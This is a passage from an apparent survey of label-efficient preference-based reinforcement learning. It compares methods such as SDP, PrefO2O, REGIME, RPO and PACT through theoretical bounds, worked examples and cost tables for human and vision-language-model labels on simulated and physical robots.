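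By contrast, if nearly all the stored behaviour is good, labels may add little, since imitation alone gives a good policy. Yang and colleagues tested this by training on their dataset with a reward of zero for every step. On Push, this scored 57.5, compared with 59.1 for OPRIDE with ten labels, so the labels seem to have added almost nothing. On Sweep, it scored 29.0, compared with 78.5 for OPRIDE. However, the Push result is hard to interpret because another of their tables gives a score of only 1.2 for a single query, which they also describe as behaviour cloning. Offline studies should therefore report the score from the same data without labels, and use one consistent baseline.

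### Learning before the first label

A learner can also train on stored behaviour before anyone answers a query. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* presents FB-PbRL, which uses unlabelled trajectories to learn which states tend to follow from each action under many possible goals. It also learns a policy that takes a goal as input, written as a list of numbers z. FB-PbRL then uses the preference labels to find the z that best matches the preferred segments. Because z contains only a few hundred numbers, finding it takes less information than training a new reward network. But the resulting goal can lie far from anything in the data, so FB-PbRL also adjusts the pre-trained networks to fit the labels.

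*Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) uses stored behaviour that is uniformly poor. Its method, sub-optimal data pre-training (SDP), gives every step of this behaviour the lowest possible reward and trains the reward model on these values. An untrained reward model might by chance give a high reward to a robot lying on the floor, and correcting this would take human labels. After pre-training, the model gives such behaviour a low reward without needing those labels.

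SDP also puts the poor data in the replay buffer and lets the agent practise briefly before the first query. The first clips then come from this new practice, so the person doesn't label behaviour that the reward model already scores as poor. Training then continues with an ordinary method such as PEBBLE, which uses labels and new steps as usual.

In the main experiments, the poor data were 50,000 steps from a random policy. Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to PEBBLE, RUNE, SURF and Meta-Reward-Net on nine locomotion and manipulation tasks, keeping the label budget the same with and without it. SDP significantly improved final performance or learning speed in 23 of the 36 combinations of method and task, and never made either significantly worse. They also tested SDP with 16 people.

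In a simulator, 50,000 random steps cost 2.5 cents, less than two labels. On the hypothetical robot, they would take 83 minutes and cost $6.94, so SDP would have to save more than 400 labels to recover that cost, unless the data already existed.

SDP relies on the stored behaviour being poor. A walking robot that acts at random rarely does anything useful, so assigning its behaviour the minimum reward causes little error. If the data included some good strides, SDP would train the reward model to rate them as low as falls, and people would have to provide labels to correct this.

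### Carrying preferences to a new task

*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reuses preference data from one or more earlier tasks and needs no human labels on the new one. The agent still has to practise the new task in its environment, unlike in offline learning, where the steps are fixed and the labels vary.

In the offline phase, PrefO2O learns to summarise each segment as a list of numbers. For each pair of segments, it subtracts one summary from the other and compresses the result into a representation of how the two differ. Training encourages these representations to be similar across tasks while still indicating which segment people preferred. PrefO2O also trains a reward model on the summaries.

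On the new task, the reward model gives the agent a starting point. As the agent practises, PrefO2O matches new pairs of segments to labelled pairs from the earlier tasks and uses the old labels to label the new pairs. For example, suppose a new pair matches one old pair, in which people preferred the first segment, with a weight of 0.7, and another, in which they preferred the second, with a weight of 0.3. The new pair then gets a pseudo-label of 0.7 for its first segment. New pairs that look unlike the earlier data count for less. The reward model keeps training on these pseudo-labels while the policy learns online.

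Wang and colleagues report that PrefO2O matched or outperformed methods trained with real human feedback on manipulation and locomotion tasks, and that it worked across different robot bodies. The method depends on people wanting similar things in the old and new tasks. If people preferred fast movements in every earlier task, the pseudo-labels could favour a fast arm even when the new task is to carry a full cup of water. The agent would need new human labels to learn to move slowly.

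The total label count should also include the labels from earlier tasks. If those tasks used 1,500 labels, reusing them for ten new tasks adds 150 to each new task's count, while reusing them for only one adds all 1,500. Environment steps can't be divided this way because the agent has to practise each new task separately.

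## REGIME: separate bounds for trajectories and labels

Like MoP-RL, REGIME learns how its environment responds to actions before anyone labels a clip. Zhan, Uehara, Sun and Lee presented the algorithm at a workshop in 2023 as *How to Query Human Feedback Efficiently in RL?* and revised the full paper, *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, in 2024. They proved how many trajectories and how many labels are enough for REGIME to find a nearly optimal policy. For environments with a finite number of states, the bound on trajectories grows with the number of states, but the bound on labels does not.

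### From exploration to policy

REGIME works in six steps:

1. The agent explores without any reward and learns a dynamics model.
2. Using this model, the program looks for two policies that would behave differently in a way that earlier pairs don't cover. It repeats this until it has N pairs of policies.
3. The agent runs both policies of each pair in the real environment, which gives N pairs of trajectories.
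4. People say which trajectory in each pair is better. All N queries can go out at once, to as many people as are available.
5. The program fits a reward to the answers by minimising the usual cross-entropy loss.
6. It returns the policy with the highest predicted reward under the dynamics model.

PEBBLE's exploration before the first query is the practical counterpart of the first step, though PEBBLE goes on asking for labels as it learns.

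The second step needs a measure of what the earlier pairs cover. REGIME describes behaviour by a list of features, such as how far a robot walks and how high it holds its body. Let x be the difference between the average features of two policies. The program picks the pair with the largest value of

xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x

where Σ starts as a multiple of the identity matrix and grows by xxᵀ for every pair chosen. A difference in a direction that earlier pairs already cover therefore scores low.

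For example, suppose there are only two possible pairs. The policies in pair A differ by 2 in distance and not at all in height, so x = (2, 0), and those in pair B differ by 1 in height, so x = (0, 1). If Σ starts as the identity matrix, it stays diagonal, and the choices go as follows:

| Round | Diagonal of Σ | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 4.00 | 1.00 | A |
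| 2 | 5, 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | B |
| 3 | 5, 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | A |
| 4 | 9, 2 | 0.44 | 0.50 | B |

The scores don't depend on the labels, so REGIME can choose every query before collecting any labels. Collecting all the labels at the start worked badly in the 2017 experiments, but those clips came from an untrained policy. REGIME instead looks for policies that behave differently from one another.

### What the proof assumes

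The guarantee depends on two assumptions about the reward and the person. First, the true reward is a weighted sum of features that the program already knows:

reward at step h = φₕ(s, a) · θₕ

Here φₕ(s, a) is a list of d numbers describing action a in state s, and θₕ is a list of d unknown weights, which are all the program has to learn. Second, people answer according to the Bradley-Terry model, applied to the total reward, or return, of a whole trajectory. Each label in this section therefore compares two complete episodes, which can take a person much longer than comparing two short clips.

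REGIME also needs a method that learns accurate dynamics without a reward. Such methods exist for finite environments and some larger ones with suitable structure.

### Two bounds for the same environment

Zhan and colleagues compare REGIME with an earlier algorithm by Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*. In each round, that algorithm runs two policies, gets one label on the resulting pair of trajectories, and updates its estimates. It therefore uses exactly as many labels as trajectory pairs. As Zhan and colleagues state the bounds, the numbers that suffice to find a policy within ε of the best possible return grow as follows:

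| Algorithm | Trajectory pairs | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pacchiano and colleagues | (S²Ad + κ²d²) / ε² | (S²Ad + κ²d²) / ε² |
| REGIME | (S²Ad + κ²d²) / ε² | κ²d² / ε² |

S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and d the number of features. κ measures how hard it is to use people's choices to infer the size of a difference in return. The formulas leave out constants, logarithms, the episode length H, and limits on the size of the features and weights. Each trajectory pair takes 2H environment steps.

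The S² term comes from learning the dynamics. A complete dynamics model gives the probability of each next state after each action in each state, which is S × A × S numbers, or 100,000 if there are 100 states and 10 actions. The agent can estimate these from the transitions it observes, so a person's opinion of the trajectory doesn't help with this. The agent needs labels only to learn the reward weights, and the number of weights doesn't depend on the number of states.

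The proof for REGIME keeps the two kinds of error apart. Errors in the dynamics model add a term that shrinks with more exploration. The rest of the final policy's shortfall is at most the product of two factors:

- The first measures how much the best policy and the chosen one differ in directions that the queries cover poorly. Since REGIME always picks the least covered difference, this factor shrinks roughly as √(d/N).
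- The second measures the error in the fitted weights, with well-covered directions counting most. It is at most about κ√d.

The product is κd/√N, and it falls to ε once N reaches κ²d²/ε².

If a method collects a label after every pair of episodes, the number of labels it needs can still depend on how hard the dynamics are to learn. The method in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) starts from stored preferences and then explores online, with one label per online episode. Its bound on the final policy's shortfall includes a term containing S²A, multiplied by the probability that the stored data alone would not give a nearly optimal policy. Good stored data can therefore reduce the number of online labels that the bound requires. REGIME achieves a similar reduction by exploring without labels.

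### A worked example

Take an environment with 100 states, 10 actions, 20 features and a maximum return of 1. Zhan and colleagues give the formula

κ = 2 + exp(2r) + exp(−2r)

where r is the maximum return. For r = 1, κ is about 9.5. The two terms in the bounds are then

S²Ad = 100² × 10 × 20 = 2,000,000

κ²d² = 9.5² × 20² ≈ 36,300

The earlier algorithm's label bound is proportional to the sum, about 2,036,300, while REGIME's is proportional to 36,300 alone. If the omitted factors are equal, REGIME's bound is about 56 times smaller. The required accuracy ε cancels out, leaving a ratio of 1 + S²A / (κ²d).

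The printed formula for κ seems too large. The paper defines κ as the largest value of 1/σ′(x) for x between −r and r, where σ is the Bradley-Terry curve, and that value is 2 + exp(r) + exp(−r). *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) uses this form, which gives a κ of about 5.1 in the example and raises the ratio to 194.

Under either formula, κ grows exponentially with the maximum return, and the advantage soon disappears:

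| Maximum return | κ as printed | Ratio of label bounds | κ from the definition | Ratio of label bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 56 | 5.1 | 194 |
| 2 | 57 | 2.6 | 9.5 | 56 |
| 3 | 405 | 1.03 | 22 | 11 |
| 5 | 22,028 | 1.00 | 150 | 1.2 |

The reason is that it is hard to infer the size of a large difference in return from people's choices. People choose a trajectory 99.3% of the time if its return is higher by 5 and 99.8% of the time if it is higher by 6, so it takes many answers to tell these two cases apart. When κ is large, learning the reward dominates both label bounds, and avoiding labels for the dynamics barely reduces the total number of labels.

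Dividing all the rewards by five would not help, because in the Bradley-Terry model the size of the returns also determines how consistent people's preferences are. With a maximum return of 1, people would prefer the best trajectory to the worst only 73% of the time. The example in which REGIME looks best therefore assumes that people are surprisingly bad at telling good behaviour from bad.

The advantage also depends on having few features. Without a compact description of the environment, each state-action pair would need its own feature, so d would be 1,000 instead of 20. With the printed κ, the ratio would then fall from 56 to about 2.

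### Comparing actions instead of trajectories

Zhan and colleagues propose avoiding the exponential growth by having the person compare actions instead of trajectories. The person looks at one state and says which of two actions is better, assuming that the agent acts optimally afterwards. κ then depends on the most that a single wrong action can reduce the return, which is often much less than the maximum return.

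Suppose an episode can earn a return of 10, but one bad action never lowers the return by more than 1 because the agent can recover. Then κ is about 22,000 for trajectory comparisons and 5.1 for action comparisons. The label bound contains κ², so comparing actions makes it much smaller. But actions are harder to compare, because the person has to know what an ideal agent would do next, whereas someone comparing two recorded episodes can judge what happened. Every step of the episode also requires its own set of action comparisons.

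### Limits of the comparison

The ratio of 56 compares upper bounds, so it does not prove that the earlier algorithm needs 56 times as many labels. A better analysis of the same algorithm might lower its bound. The abstract of *Dueling RL* gives a guarantee that seems to correspond to a leading term of S²d instead of S²Ad. Changing only that term would reduce the ratio in the example to between 6 and 7.

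The two algorithms are also designed for different goals. Pacchiano and colleagues want the agent to perform well while it learns, and they allow a reward that depends on the whole trajectory and can't be divided among its steps. REGIME only has to produce a good policy at the end, so its exploratory policies can perform arbitrarily badly.

The bounds are also not predictions of how many labels a real project would need. With ε = 0.1, REGIME's formula gives 3.6 million labels in the example, or about 4,000 hours of work at four seconds each, even before including the omitted factors. One of those factors is the episode length, H. In the full theorem, the label bound grows as H⁵ with everything else fixed, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by 32. The query bound for PEPS, the algorithm mentioned at the beginning, grows only linearly with H, although it also contains S²A. REGIME's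 advantage over a bound of that kind is therefore clearest when there are many states and the episodes are short.

Deep networks don't meet the assumptions. PEBBLE's reward model learns its own features while it fits the labels, so there is no fixed, known d. Its simulated robots also have continuous states, which make S infinite. For some environments with continuous states, Zhan and colleagues give a second version of REGIME in which neither bound depends on S, but it requires both the dynamics and the reward to be linear in the known features. Its exploration term contains d⁵, which is 3.2 million for 20 features, and another factor that depends on the set of policies.

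The second step of REGIME is also hard to carry out in practice. With 100 states and 10 actions, there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to choose one action for each state, even if the policy never changes during an episode. Ordinary planning avoids checking them all by working backwards from the end of the episode. This works because the return is a sum over steps, but REGIME's score for a pair of policies is not such a sum. Wu and Sun say it is unclear how to find the pair with the highest score, and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a proof that maximising such a score is intractable even in a finite environment with known dynamics. The label bound therefore shows how much information people would have to supply, but not that a usable program could learn from that amount.

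### Asking only when the answer is uncertain

Wu and Sun designed an algorithm that runs in a reasonable time and decides in each round whether a label is worth requesting. To explore, it adds random noise to its estimates of reward and long-run value, and follows the policy that looks best under the noisy estimates. It then compares a trajectory from this policy with one from the previous round's policy, because two trajectories from the same policy would be nearly identical once the policy had stopped changing much.

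The program samples pairs of plausible reward models and measures how much they disagree about the difference in return between the two trajectories. If one model estimates the difference as 0.9 and another as 0.2, they disagree by 0.7. The program requests a label only if the average disagreement is above a threshold. Christiano and colleagues also used disagreement between reward models, but to choose which pairs of trajectories to label, not to decide whether to request a label.

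The threshold controls a trade-off between labels and regret. Regret is the total return the agent loses during learning by not following the best policy. If the best policy earns 1 and the two policies in a round earn 0.8 and 0.6, that round adds 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 to the regret. For T rounds and a threshold of T^(−β), with β between 0 and ½, the regret grows at most as T^(1−β) and the number of queries as T^(2β). Ignoring all other factors, a million rounds would give:

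| β | Regret | Regret per round | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 31,600 | 0.032 | 1,000 |
| 1/3 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 |

Reducing the regret per round tenfold takes a hundred times as many queries. A lower bound that Wu and Sun take from Sekhari and colleagues shows that no algorithm can improve on this rate in every environment. This is stronger evidence than the gap between REGIME and *Dueling RL*, because here the upper and lower bounds agree, at least in how they depend on T.

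If the threshold stays fixed, the bound on queries doesn't depend on T. The algorithm eventually estimates the reward accurately enough to stop querying, and it can then keep training without new labels.

Wu and Sun's algorithm can actually be run, but its query bound grows much faster with the number of features, d. To reach a given regret per round in a long run, the bound grows as d⁵, compared with d² for REGIME's labels. With 20 features, d⁵ is 8,000 times d², though the two papers scale their features differently and Wu and Sun say that their dependence on d may be loose.

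### Choosing queries by experimental design

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also use random noise to explore, but any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can do the policy learning. Their basic method, RPO, draws a random reward close to its current estimate, trains a policy on it, and asks a person to compare that policy with the previous one. A second version, meant to find a good final policy, needs a number of rounds that grows as κd³/ε², with one label per round. If κ means the same in both papers, this label bound is smaller than REGIME's whenever κ is larger than d. With 20 features and κ computed from its definition, κ is already larger than d at a maximum return of 3.

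This bound does not count all the environment steps, because each round includes a complete run of the reinforcement learning algorithm, which may take millions of steps. REGIME's trajectory bound does count exploration.

RPO would also need a person to answer after every round. An improved version, LRPO-OD, collects unlabeled trajectory pairs until they contain enough new information, then sends a batch of queries that people can answer in parallel. The number of batches grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The bound is 179 batches for 10,000 rounds and 312 for a million, assuming 20 features, a new batch whenever the information measure doubles, and the remaining constants set to 1.

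LRPO-OD chooses the queries in each batch by D-optimal design, a method from statistics for planning informative experiments. It adds the pair that most increases the determinant of a matrix V, which records the feature differences covered so far, much as Σ does in REGIME. The two rules are closely related because

det(V + xxᵀ) = det(V) × (1 + xᵀ V⁻¹ x)

The pair that increases the determinant most therefore also has the highest REGIME score. In the third round of the earlier example, the diagonal was 5 and 2, so the determinant was 10. Pair A would raise it to 18 and pair B to 15, so both rules choose A. However, REGIME searches all possible policies for the best pair, while LRPO-OD searches only the trajectories it has already collected, which is easy.

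The program stops adding queries once the determinant reaches the value it would have if people had labelled every pair in the batch once. If many pairs are nearly alike, a few well-chosen ones are enough. The theory doesn't guarantee a saving, though, because in the worst case an algorithm with regret of order √T still needs a number of queries proportional to T.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested their methods on a simulated cart balancing a pole. PPO trained the policies, and a simulated teacher answered comparisons using the true reward. Each run allowed at most 150 comparisons, up to five in each of 30 rounds. Over ten runs, RPO and both batched versions, with and without D-optimal design, performed about as well as PPO trained on the true reward. LRPO-OD performed best and used significantly fewer queries than the others. In the version evaluated only on the final policy, the agents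 performed poorly during training but learned good policies by the end, and LRPO-OD again needed the fewest queries.

The researchers contrast RPO's 150 queries with the 4,915,200 times that the PPO baseline read the true reward. But RPO trained for much longer, making 30 PPO updates in each of 30 rounds, or 900 in total. The baseline's figure appears to come from 50 updates of 98,304 steps each. If RPO's updates were the same size, it took about 88 million environment steps, 18 times as many as the baseline.

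In this simulator, the extra steps hardly matter. A full run took less than three minutes on one graphics card, while a person would need ten minutes to answer 150 queries at four seconds each. But 88 million steps would take more than three months on a single robot running at ten steps a second.

The experiment shows that choosing queries by design can save labels in practice, but it covers only one easy task, and the teacher's answers came from the task's own reward. It also doesn't test REGIME, whose search over policies the researchers deliberately avoided.

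## Physical robots and labels from vision-language models: when the prices change

Unlike the cart-pole simulator, a physical robot takes its steps in real time, wears out with use, and often needs a person nearby to stop it or put objects back. Labels can also cost much less if a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, answers the queries instead of a person.

The table applies the earlier cost formula to a run of 100,000 steps and 728 labels. It uses the same hypothetical prices as before, plus $15 an hour for a person who watches the robot and an assumed 0.1 cents for each answer from a model.

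| Setting | Steps | Labels | Saved by halving steps | Saved by halving labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, person answers | $0.05 | $12.13 | 0.2% | 50% |
| Simulator, model answers | $0.05 | $0.73 | 3% | 47% |
| Attended robot, person answers | $55.56 | $12.13 | 41% | 9% |
| Attended robot, model answers | $55.56 | $0.73 | 49% | 1% |

In the simulator, only label savings matter, and they come to only 36 cents once a model answers the queries. On the attended robot, step savings matter far more. The robot costs $5 an hour, and paying someone $15 an hour to watch it quadruples the price of each step.

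### Steering and watching

People often give feedback to real robots by taking over the controls. In HIL-SERL, an operator watches a robot arm and steers it with a hand controller when it goes wrong. An off-policy algorithm learns from both the robot's steps and the operator's. PACT, introduced in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), adds preference labels to this method.

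PACT gets its labels from the takeovers. At the first step of each one, it records the operator's action and the action the policy would have taken, and treats the operator's as preferred. If the critic rated the policy's action at 0.8 and the operator's at 0.5, PACT lowers the critic's targets for the stretch of poor behaviour that led to the takeover. It subtracts the full 0.3 difference at the end of the stretch but only 0.015 at the start, where the robot may not have gone wrong yet. A separate loss term pulls the policy towards the operator's action.

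The paper gives the length of each training run and the share of robot steps that the operator controlled. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of the minutes spent steering. If the operator watched for the rest of the run, the human time divides as follows:

| Task | HIL-SERL: steering | HIL-SERL: watching | PACT: steering | PACT: watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 10 min | 13 min | 4 min | 17 min |
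| Insertion | 23 min | 28 min | 10 min | 20 min |
| Pick | 27 min | 48 min | 12 min | 34 min |
| Pick and place | 61 min | 50 min | 35 min | 60 min |
| Assembly | 80 min | 63 min | 58 min | 64 min |
| Average | 40 min | 40 min | 24 min | 39 min |

With PACT, the operator spent about 38% of the human time correcting the robot, which also supplied the labels, and 62% watching it. PACT cut correction time by 41% compared with HIL-SERL, but total human time by only 22%, because the operator watched for almost as long as before. Average success rose from 58% to 82.5%, even though the runs were shorter. The estimate of human time leaves out the 20 demonstrations that people recorded for each task.

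Liu and colleagues describe the preference pairs as having zero cost. Collecting them takes no extra time, but it requires a person to be there to take over from the robot.

Human corrections can also be wrong. *Q-OIL* (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three tasks and compared each correction with the robot's own action, using reference estimates of long-run value. The human action was better in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. PACT's rule that the operator's action is always preferable would have mislabeled many such corrections.

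Ordinary preference queries would take up even less of the time on a real robot. In a simulated window-opening task, *Residual Reward Models* (2025) used 400 answers from five volunteers, spread over the first 200,000 steps. At four seconds each, the answers take 27 minutes. A robot running at ten steps a second would need five and a half hours for the same steps. Someone who had to watch it throughout would spend only 8% of that time answering, and could do much of it while watching.

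### Putting the objects back

Robot run times can leave out much of the time an experiment takes. In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) timed a session in which a robot arm had to seat a rope in two clips. The session lasted 5.2 hours and produced 104 minutes of recorded motion. The other three and a half hours went to resets, placing objects and pauses.

People controlled the arm for about half of the recorded motion in the training data for that task, counting demonstrations. If the same was true of the timed session, steering took about 54 minutes and watching took about 50 minutes. A method that removed all the steering would then have saved only about a sixth of the operator's time.

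Mulligan tries to make episodes more useful by starting some of them from positions where the policy failed before. This resembles asking preference queries about behaviour the policy still gets wrong. In one simulated task, 95% of a policy's failures came from 25% of the starting positions, so episodes spread evenly across those positions mostly showed the operator what the robot could already do. With the same number of episodes, the full method ended 10 to 34 percentage points above evenly spread collection on three real tasks. Part of that gain may come from a value function that chose among the policy's actions in later rounds.

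Having an operator present costs less if the robot is doing useful work. The arm completed 98% of 1,009 data-collection episodes with operators stepping in when needed. In a factory, much of the operator's pay might then count as a production cost instead of a training cost.

Automatic corrections reduce how much a person has to steer the robot, but not necessarily how long they have to watch it. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) used one controller to guide the arm back to a demonstrated path and another to run a program of prepared movements. On five real tasks, the operator's share of control fell from 54% under HIL-SERL to 0.77%, which would be a fall from 32 minutes to 28 seconds in an hour of training. But a person was still there to override the robot for safety, and if they have to watch constantly, an hour of training still takes an hour of their time. Liu et al.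 (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, call this need for constant vigilance a "human bottleneck".

### Several images in one query

A vision-language model can answer queries without fatigue effects and can compare more than two images at once. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna ranked three, four or five images from best to worst. The queries use still images instead of clips, so the model judges task progress rather than the arm's motion.

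In each round, a simulated robot arm makes one 500-step attempt at the task, and the program stores every image. For each query, the program picks images at random from all those stored and sends them to the vision-language model with a description of the task. The rest of the loop follows PEBBLE.

The reward model learns from rankings through the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeller picks the best image, then the best of those left, and so on. For three images, the probability of the ranking A, B, C is

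P(A ≻ B ≻ C) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B) + exp R(C)] × exp R(B) / [exp R(B) + exp R(C)]

If the predicted rewards are 2, 1 and 0, the probability of the ranking is 0.67 × 0.73, or about 0.49. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, here 0.72, which raises the probability of the rankings the vision-language model gave. With two images, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

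Katkuri and colleagues compared this with three alternatives. The first splits each ranking into all the pairs it implies and trains on them with the Bradley-Terry loss. The second uses one call per pair. The third, an earlier method called RL-VLM-F, uses two calls per pair, one to describe the images and one to choose between them.

Each run lasted 100,000 steps. After 18 rounds of exploration, the program sent four queries in each of the remaining 182 rounds, or 728 in total. The table shows average success over five runs on three Meta-World tasks.

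| Method | Model calls | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce, 3 images | 728 | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Plackett-Luce, 4 images | 728 | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Plackett-Luce, 5 images | 728 | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Rankings of 4 split into pairs | 728 | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Single pairs | 728 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| RL-VLM-F | 1,456 | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| SAC with the true reward | 0 | 86% | 100% | 88% |

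The results don't show that rankings are better than pairs. Katkuri and colleagues emphasise that at least one ranking size did well on each task, but choosing the best of three sizes after seeing the results favours their method. Across the three tasks, rankings of four averaged 58% and single pairs 55%, a small difference given standard errors of around 20 points on Door Close. Rankings of four also showed the model twice as many images in the same number of calls.

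Cutting the number of calls to 182, with one ranking of three images per round, lowered average success on Drawer Open to 49%, and individual runs ranged from 0% to 85%. Some of those runs matched RL-VLM-F with an eighth of the calls, but nobody could have predicted which ones.

The method also needed human work that the call count doesn't include. The researchers had to try several camera positions, and they made the robot arm transparent so that it wouldn't hide the objects, which is impossible with a real arm. For Button Press, they told the model to judge the visible length of the button's shaft. They report that the models they tried performed poorly on grasping, and that in preliminary tests on another task, a smaller open model produced no successful policy.

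### Seconds instead of labels

A comparison of two images and a ranking of five each count as one label. But a comparison carries at most one bit of information, while a ranking of K items carries at most log₂(K!) bits, since there are K! possible orders. The last column shows how quickly a person would have to rank the items to give as much information per second as someone who compares a pair in four seconds.

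| Items ranked | Implied pairs | Maximum information | Break-even time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 bits | 4 seconds |
| 3 | 3 | 2.6 bits | 10 seconds |
| 4 | 6 | 4.6 bits | 18 seconds |
| 5 | 10 | 6.9 bits | 28 seconds |

Counting every pair a ranking implies would overstate the information it adds, because some pairs follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Someone who needs 40 seconds to rank five clips would give more information per query than someone who compares pairs, but less per second.

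The effort needed to compare two clips also depends on the clips themselves, and *SENIOR* selects pairs with clearly different motion to make the comparison easier. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that researchers can measure feedback by the time spent per query as well as by the number of queries.

The number of demonstrations alone doesn't show how much human time they took. In *Real2Sem2Real* (2026), one remotely controlled demonstration took about 48 seconds of human time, including resets. At that rate, ten would take about eight minutes. In *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026), an operator needed 230 attempts and 35 minutes to record ten acceptable demonstrations, or 210 seconds each, although each lasted at most five seconds.

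Some studies report how much time people spend giving feedback. The 25 participants in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) spent an average of 415 seconds answering queries about robot behaviour and 654 seconds using an interface to explore that behaviour freely. Readers can use these times to compare kinds of feedback that otherwise have no common unit.

### Errors that more labels don't remove

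If the model's mistakes were independent, like those of the simulated teacher that errs at random, there would be little need to use nearly free model calls efficiently. If each answer were right 70% of the time, the majority of nine independent answers to the same query would be right 90% of the time, and more answers would bring this close to 100%. But if the model misjudges a door's angle from a certain camera position, it will probably make the same mistake all nine times.

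A reward model can be wrong even when every answer it learns from is correct. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who wants a robot to pick up a large box. Every query shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the red one. A reward model that relies only on colour fits every answer, but scores the small box higher when the colours are swapped. More queries of the same kind would not correct it, but one query about a small red box and a large blue one could.

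The person could also give a reason, such as "because it picks up the large box". Hwang and colleagues' method, ReCouPLe, turns the reason into a direction in the space where the reward model represents behaviour. It then trains the model so that the preference depends mostly on differences along that direction. They report up to 1.5 times the baselines' accuracy when features such as colour no longer matched the preference. Giving a reason takes longer than pressing a key, but it can rule out an explanation that key presses alone could not, however many the person made.

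Choosing good queries therefore still matters when a model answers them. Katkuri and colleagues tested this on Drawer Open by selecting images from different stages of the task. With the number of calls held at 182, average success rose from 27% to 93%. The result comes from only three runs, but the gain was much larger than any difference between rankings and pairs with 728 calls.

A person also has to check the model's answers. Ankile and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to judge how far each marker-insertion episode had progressed on an eight-stage scale, asking three times and taking the majority answer. It agreed with a person on 12 of 19 audited episodes and was within one stage on 18. They audited flagged and uncertain cases, so the model may have been more accurate on the rest, but asking three times didn't remove all its errors. Human labels replaced the model's wherever both existed,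 and the operator always decided whether an episode had succeeded.

The number of human labels these checks need does not depend on how many labels the model provides. If about 10% of the model's answers are wrong, a person has to check about 140 randomly chosen ones to estimate the error rate to within five percentage points, which takes nine minutes at four seconds each. The check may need repeating during a run, because the policy keeps changing and the model may make different mistakes on new behaviour. Ten checks would take an hour and a half, while a person could answer all 728 queries in 49 minutes. For a run of that size, the model would save human time only with fewer or smaller checks. A person would need 56 hours to provide the 50,000 labels in PEBBLE's largest manipulation budget, so the same ten checks would be well worth the time there.
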